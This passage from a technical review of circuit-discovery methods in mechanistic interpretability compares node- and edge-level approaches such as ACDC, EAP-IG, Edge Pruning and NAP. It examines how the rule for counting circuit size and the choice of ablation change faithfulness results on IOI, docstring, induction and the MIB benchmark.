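All three methods generally reached lower divergences with zero ablation than with resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues found this puzzling, since zeros should do more damage. They suggest that zeros may especially disrupt "negative" components, which work against the task. When they measured the model's loss on the induction task for the same circuits, the plots looked very similar.

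Conmy and colleagues also ran the methods on a version of the model with permuted weights, in which no induction circuit should exist. All methods reached much lower divergences on the trained model. But HISP and SP with zero ablation, and to some extent SP with resample ablation, could also reduce the divergence on the permuted model. They take this as a sign that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. The edge count can't explain this result, because it doesn't affect a circuit's KL divergence.

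### Docstring circuits at different sizes

For the docstring task, Conmy and colleagues report the faithfulness of several circuits under resample ablation. A higher logit difference is better.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, KL objective, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, logit-difference objective | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
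| Eight manual heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Reference circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, KL objective, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The manually identified heads form a circuit of 464 edges as published, and two of the ACDC circuits are both smaller and more faithful. The induced-subgraph rule gives the same heads only 126 edges, and at that size only the 98-edge ACDC circuit is still both smaller and more faithful.

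The manual heads look better still if size means the number of heads. ACDC's 34-edge circuit contains six heads. The manual circuit contains eight, but it has 3.7 times as many edges by the induced-subgraph rule and almost 14 times as many by the published count. Its KL divergence is 0.83, compared with 1.2 for ACDC's circuit. That improvement could seem large or small for the added size, depending on whether size is counted in heads or edges.

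Some of the edges that conversion adds to a node mask's edge count do improve faithfulness. The converted circuit's 126 edges include all 37 reference edges, and the other 89 reduce the divergence by 0.27. ACDC's 98-edge circuit has 61 more edges than the reference and a divergence 0.43 lower, which is more than twice the improvement per added edge. The comparison is rough, because ACDC's circuit may not contain all the reference edges and may include other heads, but it suggests that choosing edges individually helps here.

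The type of ablation also matters. When Conmy and colleagues repeated the logit-difference run with zero ablation and the same threshold, ACDC returned a larger circuit, with 177 edges and a KL divergence of 3.35. On induction, zero ablation had improved the results.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, measures circuit size by the number of units kept. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, its node-level circuits keep 371 of 528 nodes, or 70%. Under the induced-subgraph rule, a mask that keeps 70% of nodes keeps only about half of the edges, so the same circuit makes up a different share of the model depending on whether nodes or edges are counted.

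The toolkit also compares node and neuron circuits at the same fraction of units. With EAP-IG, both get a perfect score in a patching test. In a stricter test, where the circuit has to do the task while the rest of the model is ablated, the node circuit scores 0.35 and the neuron circuit 0.24. Circuits with the same fraction of units can have different numbers of edges, so these scores alone don't show whether node or neuron circuits are more efficient.

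### Edge circuits tested by ablating nodes

The opposite mismatch occurs when a researcher specifies a circuit by its edges but tests it by ablating nodes. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by tracing connections between heads, then measured its faithfulness by replacing the outputs of all heads outside it with averages. Heimersheim and Janiak did something similar for the docstring circuit.

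A node test keeps the whole output of each circuit head available to every later component, so all connections between the circuit's heads still work, including ones the researchers never proposed. In an edge test, only the listed connections carry information from the clean prompt. With Conmy and colleagues' IOI edge list, this cuts 761 of the 885 possible connections between the circuit's heads.

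Miller and colleagues ran both tests on the IOI circuit. They measured the *logit difference recovered*, which is the circuit's logit difference between the right and wrong name as a percentage of the full model's. At 100% the two differences are equal, and below 0% the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The original node-level test had given 87%.

The edge test gave substantially higher scores than the node test, even though it removes more of the model. When Miller and colleagues also restricted each edge to the token positions named in the original study, the median score was well over 100%. They call this concerning because this test represents the original hypothesis better than any of their others.

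A score above 100% means that the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the full model does, so a recovery of 130% is as far from the full model as 70%. It also means that the connections missing from the circuit jointly reduce the logit difference. The IOI circuit includes heads that lower the correct name's logit, and part of their input may arrive through connections missing from the edge list. If so, the node test would keep that input and the edge test would remove it.

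The gap between 87% and the new median is due partly to how the scores were calculated, as well as to the difference between nodes and edges. The original figure is the average logit difference of the ablated model divided by that of the full model, while the new one is a median over prompts. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages of individual prompts gives substantially higher scores than dividing the averages. A few prompts had recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent. They also used 100 prompts to compute the mean activations, compared with about seven per template in the original study, and found that the score rises with that number. Comparing their own node and edge tests with each other is therefore more informative than comparing either with 87%.

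On IOI, they also found lower scores with resample ablation than with mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for node ablation. IOI scores were also consistently lower when they ignored the circuit's token positions.

On the docstring task, the effect of switching from nodes to edges depends on the ablation value. The original measure of faithfulness is the percentage of prompts on which the correct variable name gets the highest score. Miller and colleagues conclude that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit significantly less if they had used resample ablation on edges instead of nodes, and might have trusted it more if they had used mean ablation on edges. Restricting the circuit to its stated token positions also had a large effect, and the low scores suggest that the model does significant computation at other positions.

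The resample result agrees with the figures from Conmy and colleagues, where the eight heads with all their connections are more faithful than the 37-edge reference. Node testing therefore made the docstring circuit look more faithful than its edge list is, but on IOI it gave a lower logit difference than the edge test. Because the two differences go in opposite directions, readers can't correct for the mismatch by adjusting every published score the same way.

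Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit as it was originally defined, with edge ablation if it was defined by edges and at particular token positions if it was defined at those positions. If a circuit consists only of a node mask, node ablation and edge ablation give it the same score, so either can be used.

### Small circuits with the scores of larger ones

Testing an edge circuit by its nodes includes connections that are not in its edge list. If these extra connections improve faithfulness, the circuit has an unfair advantage in a plot of faithfulness against size, because it appears at the size of its edge list but with the faithfulness of a larger circuit. The docstring reference, for example, would appear at 37 edges with the score of its six heads and all 82 connections that the induced-subgraph rule gives them.

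*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures how large this advantage can be in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task resembles induction. Each prompt contains five random tokens, a target token, ten other tokens, and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. In the corrupted prompts, different random tokens replace the repeated five.

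The researchers wanted to know whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common tokens. They made four sets of prompts with tokens of different frequencies, plus a control set that mixed them. They ran ACDC three times for each set and model, which gave 75 circuits, and applied two tests:

- *Edge-level evaluation* keeps only the edges that ACDC selected.
- *Source-level evaluation* keeps every edge leaving any node that is the source of at least one selected edge. This is the outgoing-edge rule applied to the circuit's source nodes.

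The largest difference appears in what the paper calls the universal core, the edges that ACDC selected for all five sets of prompts. Depending on the model, the core's accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 in the edge-level test and between 0.51 and 0.99 in the source-level test. The gap was 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.85 for the largest, where accuracy rose from about 0.12 to about 0.97 when each source node's other outgoing edges were available. The full ACDC circuits for the largest model, which contain the core and many other edges, averaged only 0.88 in the edge-level test.

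The conclusion about the core depends on whether it is tested at source level or edge level. The source-level test suggests that the shared edges almost suffice for the task in the largest model. At edge level they mostly fail, and the circuit also needs edges that ACDC selected for only some sets of prompts. Adding the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in the four larger models.

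Source-level evaluation also gives the same score to any two circuits whose edges start at the same nodes, even if they have few edges in common. The study is about such differences. ACDC selected somewhat different edges for rare and common tokens, but edges unique to one set of prompts improved accuracy on the other sets almost as much as on their own. The paper concludes that the circuits differ in structure, but that there is no reliable evidence they compute different things. Source-level scores could not have tested this for edges that start at the same nodes.

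The 85-point gap isn't typical of the error in published faithfulness scores, because the core leaves unusually large room for improvement. It is an intersection of several circuits, and no algorithm chose it to do the task alone. In the four larger models, the full ACDC circuits have average edge-level accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96 on their own prompts, so a source-level test could raise these averages by at most 0.12. The source-level test's advantage is largest for small, incomplete circuits, at the end of the plot where methods are compared on how few edges they use.

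### Edge methods at matched sizes

Comparing methods that all select edges requires no conversion, provided the researchers also test by edges. Bhaskar and colleagues made such a comparison when they introduced Edge Pruning in 2024. Edge Pruning learns a mask by gradient descent, using the same kind of random, smooth mask values as SP, but with one value for each edge.

It also has a mask value for every node. An edge survives only if both its own mask value and that of its source node are 1:

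$$\tilde z_{(u,v)} = z_{(u,v)} \times z_u.$$

Bhaskar and colleagues first tried edge masks alone but had difficulty reaching very small circuits in training. They added node masks, which can remove all of a node's outgoing edges at once. The edge masks can still remove individual edges between the nodes that remain.

They compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 Small, using separate examples to find and test the circuits. The hardest task was a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, on which they compared circuits with about 3.4% of the model's edges:

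| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | KL divergence, 400 examples | KL divergence, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

For comparison, choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69. On the same task, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit that had 2.65 times as many edges (roughly 400 against 1,050 in GPT-2 Small). Its lead was smaller on IOI with one template and on a pronoun task, where it was slightly better than the other methods for smaller circuits and about level with them for larger ones. The circuit size used for the comparison therefore affects the result even without conversion.

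Bhaskar and colleagues left SP and HISP out of these experiments because Conmy and colleagues had "found them to perform much worse than ACDC". That overstates the 2023 results for SP, which trailed ACDC by about 0.05 in edge AUC in the main comparison and only slightly in the induction experiment. Both comparisons also used converted node masks, so the way the earlier paper counted edges may partly explain why Bhaskar and colleagues left out node methods.

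Edge Pruning's results suggest that SP's weakness did not come from learning masks by gradient descent. Edge Pruning also learns masks this way, but over edges, and it beats ACDC at the same circuit size on the harder tasks. With zero ablation, it also recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly, whereas SP had found the right nodes but scored only about 0.8 over edges. However, the two methods also differ in other ways, including how they control circuit size. Bhaskar and colleagues did not train a node-only version under the same conditions, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from masking edges.

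*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also compares ACDC and EAP-IG, which both select edges, at matched circuit sizes. The table gives each circuit's accuracy on the kind of prompts used to find it. The last two columns describe the smallest EAP-IG circuits tested that reached at least half of the full model's accuracy.

| Model | ACDC | EAP-IG, same size | EAP-IG, larger circuit | Size relative to ACDC |
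|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 1.5× |
| Pythia-160m | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 2× |
| Pythia-410m | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 3× |
| Pythia-1b | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 3× |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 5× |

The paper attributes EAP-IG's low scores to ranking each edge separately. The highest-ranked edges may not connect to each other, so they may not form a working circuit. The gaps in faithfulness are much larger than the slight advantage in the induction experiment, and they do not involve conversion. They also differ from the ROC results, where EAP, a related method, beat ACDC on two of three tasks. So agreement with a human-made list of edges is a poor guide to which method finds faithful small circuits.

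Even when every circuit consists of edges, which curve looks better can depend on the faithfulness target. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares EAP-IG circuits for IOI in a standard model and an adversarially trained one. The standard model needs fewer edges to reach 70% faithfulness, and both need the same number to reach 80% and 85%. To reach 90%, the standard model needs 4,000 edges and the adversarially trained one needs 1,000. To reach 95%, they need 16,000 and 2,000. The area under the curve is still higher for the standard model, at 0.87 against 0.60, because it also counts small circuits that are far from faithful.

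## Benchmark rules that put heads, neurons and connections on one scale

To compare methods at equal circuit size, a public benchmark needs a single unit of size, fixed before anyone submits a circuit. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, accepts circuits made of nodes, neurons or edges and measures them all in edges. It applies the outgoing-edge rule, which includes every edge that leaves a kept node, even edges to dropped nodes.

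The benchmark covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA), and ARC, a set of school science questions with an Easy and a Challenge part. It tests GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each only on tasks it can perform reasonably well. It evaluates all circuits with resample ablation.

### The weighted edge count

In *MIB*, a "neuron" is one dimension of any hidden vector. A node therefore usually has as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which is 768 in GPT-2 Small. Keeping one of these 768 neurons counts as keeping all of the node's outgoing edges to 1/768 of their full degree. The size of a circuit $C$ is

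$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|},$$

where $N_u$ is the set of neurons in node $u$ and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. Dividing by the number of edges in the full graph gives a percentage. For an edge-level circuit every fraction is 1, so the formula simply counts edges. A node that keeps a quarter of its neurons adds a quarter of its outgoing edges.

For example, a graph could have five nodes in this order: the input, head A, head B, an MLP and the output. Each node has one edge to every later node, which makes ten edges. A mask keeps head A and the MLP but drops head B, and the input counts as kept.

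| Source | All outgoing edges | MIB, whole nodes | Induced-subgraph rule | MIB, half of head A's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Head A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Head B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6.5 |

The same mask has a size of 80% under the benchmark's rule and 60% under the induced-subgraph rule. The difference is the two edges into head B, which do not affect faithfulness, as shown earlier. An edge-level method could return only the chain from the input through head A and the MLP to the output, with a size of 30%.

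In GPT-2 Small, a whole head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the graph. The benchmark's smallest size limit is 0.1%, about 32 edges, and the only whole heads that would fit are those in the last layer. Because a single whole node would exceed the smaller limits and leave several circuits empty, *MIB* runs its node-level method only on neurons. A single neuron of a first-layer head counts as about half an edge.

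The benchmark's first community competition kept the same size rule. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) repeats the formula and describes eight methods from three teams. All eight score edges or whole paths, so the competition added no new evidence on node-level methods.

### Two scores over many circuit sizes

*MIB* rescales faithfulness in the same way as Hanna and colleagues, so that $f(C)$ is 1 if circuit $C$ matches the full model's task score and 0 if it matches that of a fully ablated model. The task score is the difference in logits between the clean prompt's answer and the corrupted prompt's answer. Two scores then summarise a method's circuits $C_k$ over all sizes $k$:

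$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, and it can exceed 1 if the circuit does better than the full model. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behaviour departs from the full model's, so 0 is best. To compute CPR, the benchmark selects the components with the highest scores. For CMD it ranks components by absolute score instead, so it may also select some that work against the task.

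In practice the researchers measure $f$ at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%) and join the points with straight lines. Because the large sizes are farther apart, this rule gives 85% of the weight to the circuits at 20%, 50% and 100%, and about 7% to the six sizes up to 5% combined. The scores are therefore least sensitive to circuits in that lower range, where most interpretability researchers hope to find them.

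Under these weights, a method whose circuits recover nothing at any size below 100% gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. The CPR is above zero because the full model is the last point on the curve. Random circuits on GPT-2 Small get exactly these two scores.

### Node-level and edge-level results

*MIB* runs attribution patching on both neurons (node attribution patching, or NAP) and edges (EAP), which allows a fairly direct comparison. Both methods also have a version with integrated gradients. The table gives CMD, where lower is better. The last column shows the version of EAP-IG that varies the model's inputs.

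| Task and model | NAP | EAP | NAP-IG | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
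| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The edge version is better in every row, usually by a wide margin. The CPR results, where higher is better, are less uniform:

| Task and model | NAP | EAP | NAP-IG | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
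| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.28 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 1.85 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 1.63 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.30 | 1.29 | 1.52 | 3.20 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 1.47 | 1.49 | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 1.87 | 1.05 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
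| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 1.04 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.98 |

On multiple-choice questions, NAP-IG has the highest CPR of any method in the benchmark paper for both Gemma and Llama. It still ranks first for both models in the tables that Arad and colleagues published after the competition, where it scores 1.87 on Llama and the best new submission scores 1.22. They describe all their figures as private-test results, but the rows for the older methods match the main tables of *MIB*, not its private-test tables. NAP-IG's private-test score on Llama is 1.84, so the ranking probably holds. However, NAP-IG's CMD on the same task is worse than EAP-IG's for both models, so a high CPR doesn't mean that its circuits resemble the model.

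*MIB* also includes a six-layer model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, following the InterpBench method, and scores methods on it by AUC over edges. EAP gets 0.73 and NAP 0.30, while their integrated-gradient versions get 0.71 and 0.62, respectively. Exact edge patching, which measures the effect of every edge directly, gets only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores, so granularity may not explain NAP's low score.

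### How much the size rule could explain

*MIB* suggests that node-level circuits do poorly because each node adds many edges, which keeps these circuits from being as sparse as edge-level ones. This would be a good explanation for whole nodes, but it fits neuron circuits less well, because a single neuron can count as less than one edge and a neuron circuit can meet even the 0.1% limit. Neuron circuits are still restricted because a kept neuron sends its value to every later component, whereas an edge-level method can send a node's output to one component and withhold it from the rest.

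Switching to the induced-subgraph rule may not shrink a neuron circuit much either. The switch removes edges into components with no kept neurons. If the kept neurons are spread over nearly every component, there are few such edges, and the two rules give circuits of almost the same size.

A more generous rule would count only the connections between individual neurons that have both ends in the circuit. If a mask keeps a share $p$ of the neurons in every node, its size is $p$ under the benchmark's rule and about $p^2$ under this one. A circuit now listed at 20% would be listed at about 4%, with the same faithfulness. The sizes of edge-level circuits would not change.

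This gives a rough limit on how much of the CMD gap the size rule could explain. Write $h(k)$ for $|1 - f(C_k)|$. Moving every circuit from size $k$ to $k^2$ changes CMD to

$$\int_0^1 h(k)\, 2k\, dk.$$

If $h$ never exceeds 1 and never rises as circuits grow, the new value lies between the square of the old CMD and the old CMD. The new value equals the square only if circuits recover nothing up to some size and everything beyond it.

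For NAP-IG on IOI with GPT-2 Small, CMD could stay at 0.27 or fall to as low as 0.07. EAP-IG scores 0.03, so the size rule could account for at most about four fifths of the gap between the two methods. For six more of the eleven rows, the maximum is 80% to 90%. On MCQA with Qwen and Llama, the size rule could account for the whole gap. For Llama on the two parts of ARC, the maximum is below one half. These maximums assume a favourable rule and an unusually abrupt curve, and I expect the real share to be well below them in most rows.

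The CPR gap is harder to attribute to size. In seven of the eleven rows, plain NAP scores between 0.26 and 0.30, barely above the 0.25 that circuits would score if they recovered nothing. If these circuits recover nothing even at 50% of the model, listing them at 25% would raise the score only to 0.375. EAP scores at least 0.55 on six of those seven rows.

A better explanation for the CPR results is that helpful and harmful effects also cancel within a single neuron's score, as described earlier for HISP. NAP has to keep all of a neuron's outgoing connections or none. EAP can't split the neurons within one edge, but it can keep a node's helpful edges and drop the harmful ones, which NAP can't do under any size rule.

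### Turning scores into circuits

Most methods in the benchmark output a list of scores, so a separate step has to choose which edges go into a circuit of a given size. The simplest procedure takes the $n$ edges with the highest scores, but this can leave edges that lead nowhere, or a circuit with no path from input to output.

Greedy backward selection avoids part of this problem. It starts with a circuit that contains only the output, then repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, along with the node that edge comes from. Every added edge therefore has a path to the output. Some may still have no path from the input, so a final step removes the disconnected parts.

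The sources disagree on which edge-selection procedure produced the published results. *MIB* reports in its appendix that it took the top $n$ edges for every method except information flow routes, which needed greedy selection to work well. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes greedy selection as the benchmark's standard approach and uses it as the baseline. Its baseline CPR for EAP-IG on IOI with GPT-2 Small is 2.49, compared with 1.85 in *MIB*, so mixing figures from the two papers would be unwise.

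For a converted node mask, this removal makes the two conversion rules give the same result. In the five-node example, it leaves six edges instead of eight. A benchmark that measured size after this step would in effect apply the induced-subgraph rule to whole nodes, even if it stated the other rule. The published formula counts all outgoing edges, including the two that lie on no path from input to output. When neurons are spread over every component, the removal deletes few or no edges, because nearly every edge lies on such a path.

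Greedy selection has the same effect. Under the outgoing-edge rule, each edge gets the score of its source node, so taking the top $n$ edges includes edges from a high-scoring node into any later node. The greedy procedure only adds edges into nodes that are already in the circuit, and a node enters only when one of its outgoing edges is added. Because every node has a direct edge to the output, nodes enter in order of their scores. Once the procedure has added every available edge with a score of at least $t$, the circuit contains exactly the edges between nodes that score at least $t$, which is the induced-subgraph circuit. Two teams could therefore start from identical node scores, both report the outgoing-edge rule, and get circuits of very different sizes.

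Nikankin and colleagues replaced the greedy procedure with an integer linear program, which searches for the best set of edges as a whole. Let $a(e)$ be the score of edge $e$ and $x_e$ be 1 if the circuit includes it. The program maximises

$$\sum_e a(e)\,x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k,$$

with $k$ now the maximum number of edges. Further constraints require an incoming edge for every node in the circuit except the input, and an outgoing edge for every node except the output. Since the graph has no cycles, every selected edge then lies on a path from input to output, and no clean-up is necessary.

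This program would work badly with converted node scores. An edge from a node with a score of 10 to a node with a score of 0 adds 10 to the total, and one more edge, from the second node to the output, satisfies the constraints. The program could therefore raise the total by filling the circuit with unimportant nodes that receive edges from important ones.

Nikankin and colleagues designed the program for edge scores, but it made little difference there. When they combined it with a rule that reserves a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, CMD improved in four of six cases, by at most 0.0026. They report that in early experiments the program was much better than the greedy procedure at maximising total score, but faithfulness barely improved, which suggests that the weakness is in the scores themselves.

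Filtering the edges had larger effects. EAP-IG scores vary between samples of the training data, and on IOI with GPT-2 Small, about 9% of edges with non-negligible scores changed sign across ten samples. Removing edges with unreliable scores raised CPR in all six validation cases but made CMD much worse in some of them. For Qwen on IOI, CMD went from 0.025 to 0.285. This change is larger than the gap between NAP-IG and EAP-IG on the same task and model, so a CMD comparison between node and edge methods means little if the methods also filter their scores differently.

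### Paths converted to edges

Path scores also have to be converted into edge scores. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score whole paths from the input to the output. To enter the benchmark, they gave each edge the sum of the scores of the paths it belongs to. An edge shared by many weak paths can therefore outrank an edge on one strong path.

Brunello and colleagues checked their method against the hand-found IOI circuit. At one threshold, it found 97.5% of the reference nodes but only 47.6% of the reference edges, so comparing nodes alone would suggest nearly complete recovery. The low edge figure might be due to a fault in the method or, as discussed earlier, to a reference that connects whole groups of heads. On the benchmark itself, which uses no reference edges, the version with corrupted prompts reached a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 Small, close to the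 best results. It did poorly with Qwen on the same task (CPR 0.35, CMD 0.57), which Brunello and colleagues attribute to a search that covered too few paths in a deeper model.

### Partly kept MLPs and neuron-to-neuron edges

Interpretability researchers usually use "neuron" to mean one of an MLP's hidden values, whereas *MIB* counts the dimensions of the MLP's output. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and combines them into an output of 768 dimensions. The benchmark's formula does not transfer directly to hidden neurons, because each one writes a vector that generally touches all 768 output dimensions. Even if a method keeps only one hidden neuron, no share of output dimensions describes the circuit correctly. Defining $N_u$ as the set of hidden neurons would fix the formula for MLPs, since each hidden neuron would then add 1/3,072 of the MLP's outgoing edges.

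Conversion greatly exaggerates the size of a neuron circuit unless it uses some fractional rule. The first MLP in GPT-2 Small has 408 outgoing edges, and whole-node conversion would count all 408 for a circuit that used one of the MLP's hidden neurons. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* that treating components as indivisible can overestimate circuit size by orders of magnitude.

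Edges can instead be drawn between individual neurons, but this makes the graph enormous. Haider and colleagues report 2.3 million edges from the first MLP's outputs to the second MLP, where the component graph has one. That figure matches 768 output dimensions times 3,072 hidden neurons. Counting from hidden neurons to hidden neurons would give 9.4 million. Testing each edge separately, as ACDC does, is infeasible at this scale.

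The three ways of counting also give different sparsities for the same circuit. If a circuit keeps 10% of the hidden neurons in each of these two MLPs, the connection between them counts as one full edge in the component graph, as one tenth of an edge under a fractional rule, and as about 1% of the possible connections between hidden neurons.

Haider and colleagues avoid the problem by masking only nodes, at five levels: whole layers (which they call blocks), attention heads, MLPs, and the neurons inside attention and inside MLPs. They train all the masks together. After training, dropping a component also drops every neuron inside it. They compare sizes in nodes and report smaller circuits than earlier methods found, along with a 5- to 10-fold reduction in memory use. They also report that every MLP is necessary for IOI but most are dispensable for Greater-Than. Since the method doesn't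 mask connections, a circuit with fewer nodes need not have fewer edges. For example, ten neurons in ten different MLPs touch many more component-level edges than ten neurons in one.

### A fixed share of units

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, which instead fixes the share of units kept and never converts them to edges. This avoids having to choose between the outgoing-edge and induced-subgraph rules. It also keeps the graph small, because neurons need scores but no edges of their own.

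The comparison of node and neuron circuits for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, mentioned earlier for EAP-IG, also includes plain EAP:

| Method | Level | Patching test | Circuit alone, rest set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Nodes | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| EAP | Neurons | 0.89 | −0.35 |
| EAP-IG | Nodes | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| EAP-IG | Neurons | 1.00 | 0.24 |

With EAP, the isolated neuron circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Moving from nodes to neurons lowers the stricter score by 0.57 for EAP but only 0.11 for EAP-IG. The size of this drop therefore depends heavily on the quality of the attribution scores, and EAP's single gradient seems to be noisier for individual neurons. These results come from one model, one task and one random seed.

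Both circuits keep 70% of their units. The node circuit removes 157 heads and MLPs completely, while the neuron circuit keeps 825,754 of 1,179,648 units, which may be spread over all 528 components. If so, every component-level edge in the neuron circuit is still partly active. The benchmark's weighted count would put both circuits at roughly 70%, but under the induced-subgraph rule the neuron circuit could have all of the edges, about twice as many as the node circuit.

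The total number of units also indicates how much weight each kind of component receives. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP with 8,192 hidden neurons, and its residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. The published total matches 2,048 units per head plus the hidden neurons of the MLPs. The text describes an attention neuron as one of a head's internal channels, but each head has only 64 of those, which would give a total of 163,840. On this reconstruction, 89% of the units belong to attention heads. A method could drop every MLP neuron and still have to remove more than a fifth of the attention units to get down to 70% of all units, so readers can infer almost nothing about how sparse the MLPs are from the overall share.

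Fixed node budgets also cause problems for edge-level methods. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, Seth and colleagues ranked nodes with six methods and kept 70% of them. ACDC scored 0.21 in the patching test and 0.04 in the stricter one, while EAP scored 1.00 and 0.88. ACDC's top fifteen nodes included 13% of the heads in the hand-found circuit, while EAP's included 60%. The researchers attribute ACDC's poor results to projecting its variable number of edges onto a fixed number of nodes, not to its search.

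List position probably decided some of ACDC's top fifteen nodes. ACDC decides only whether to keep each edge, so it doesn't naturally rank the nodes those edges touch, and a fixed budget may force a choice among nodes that are effectively tied. Its top fifteen contain every head in layer 10 and no MLPs, which would be odd for a real IOI circuit but unsurprising if list position broke the ties. The study doesn't include an ACDC circuit at its own size, which would have settled the matter.
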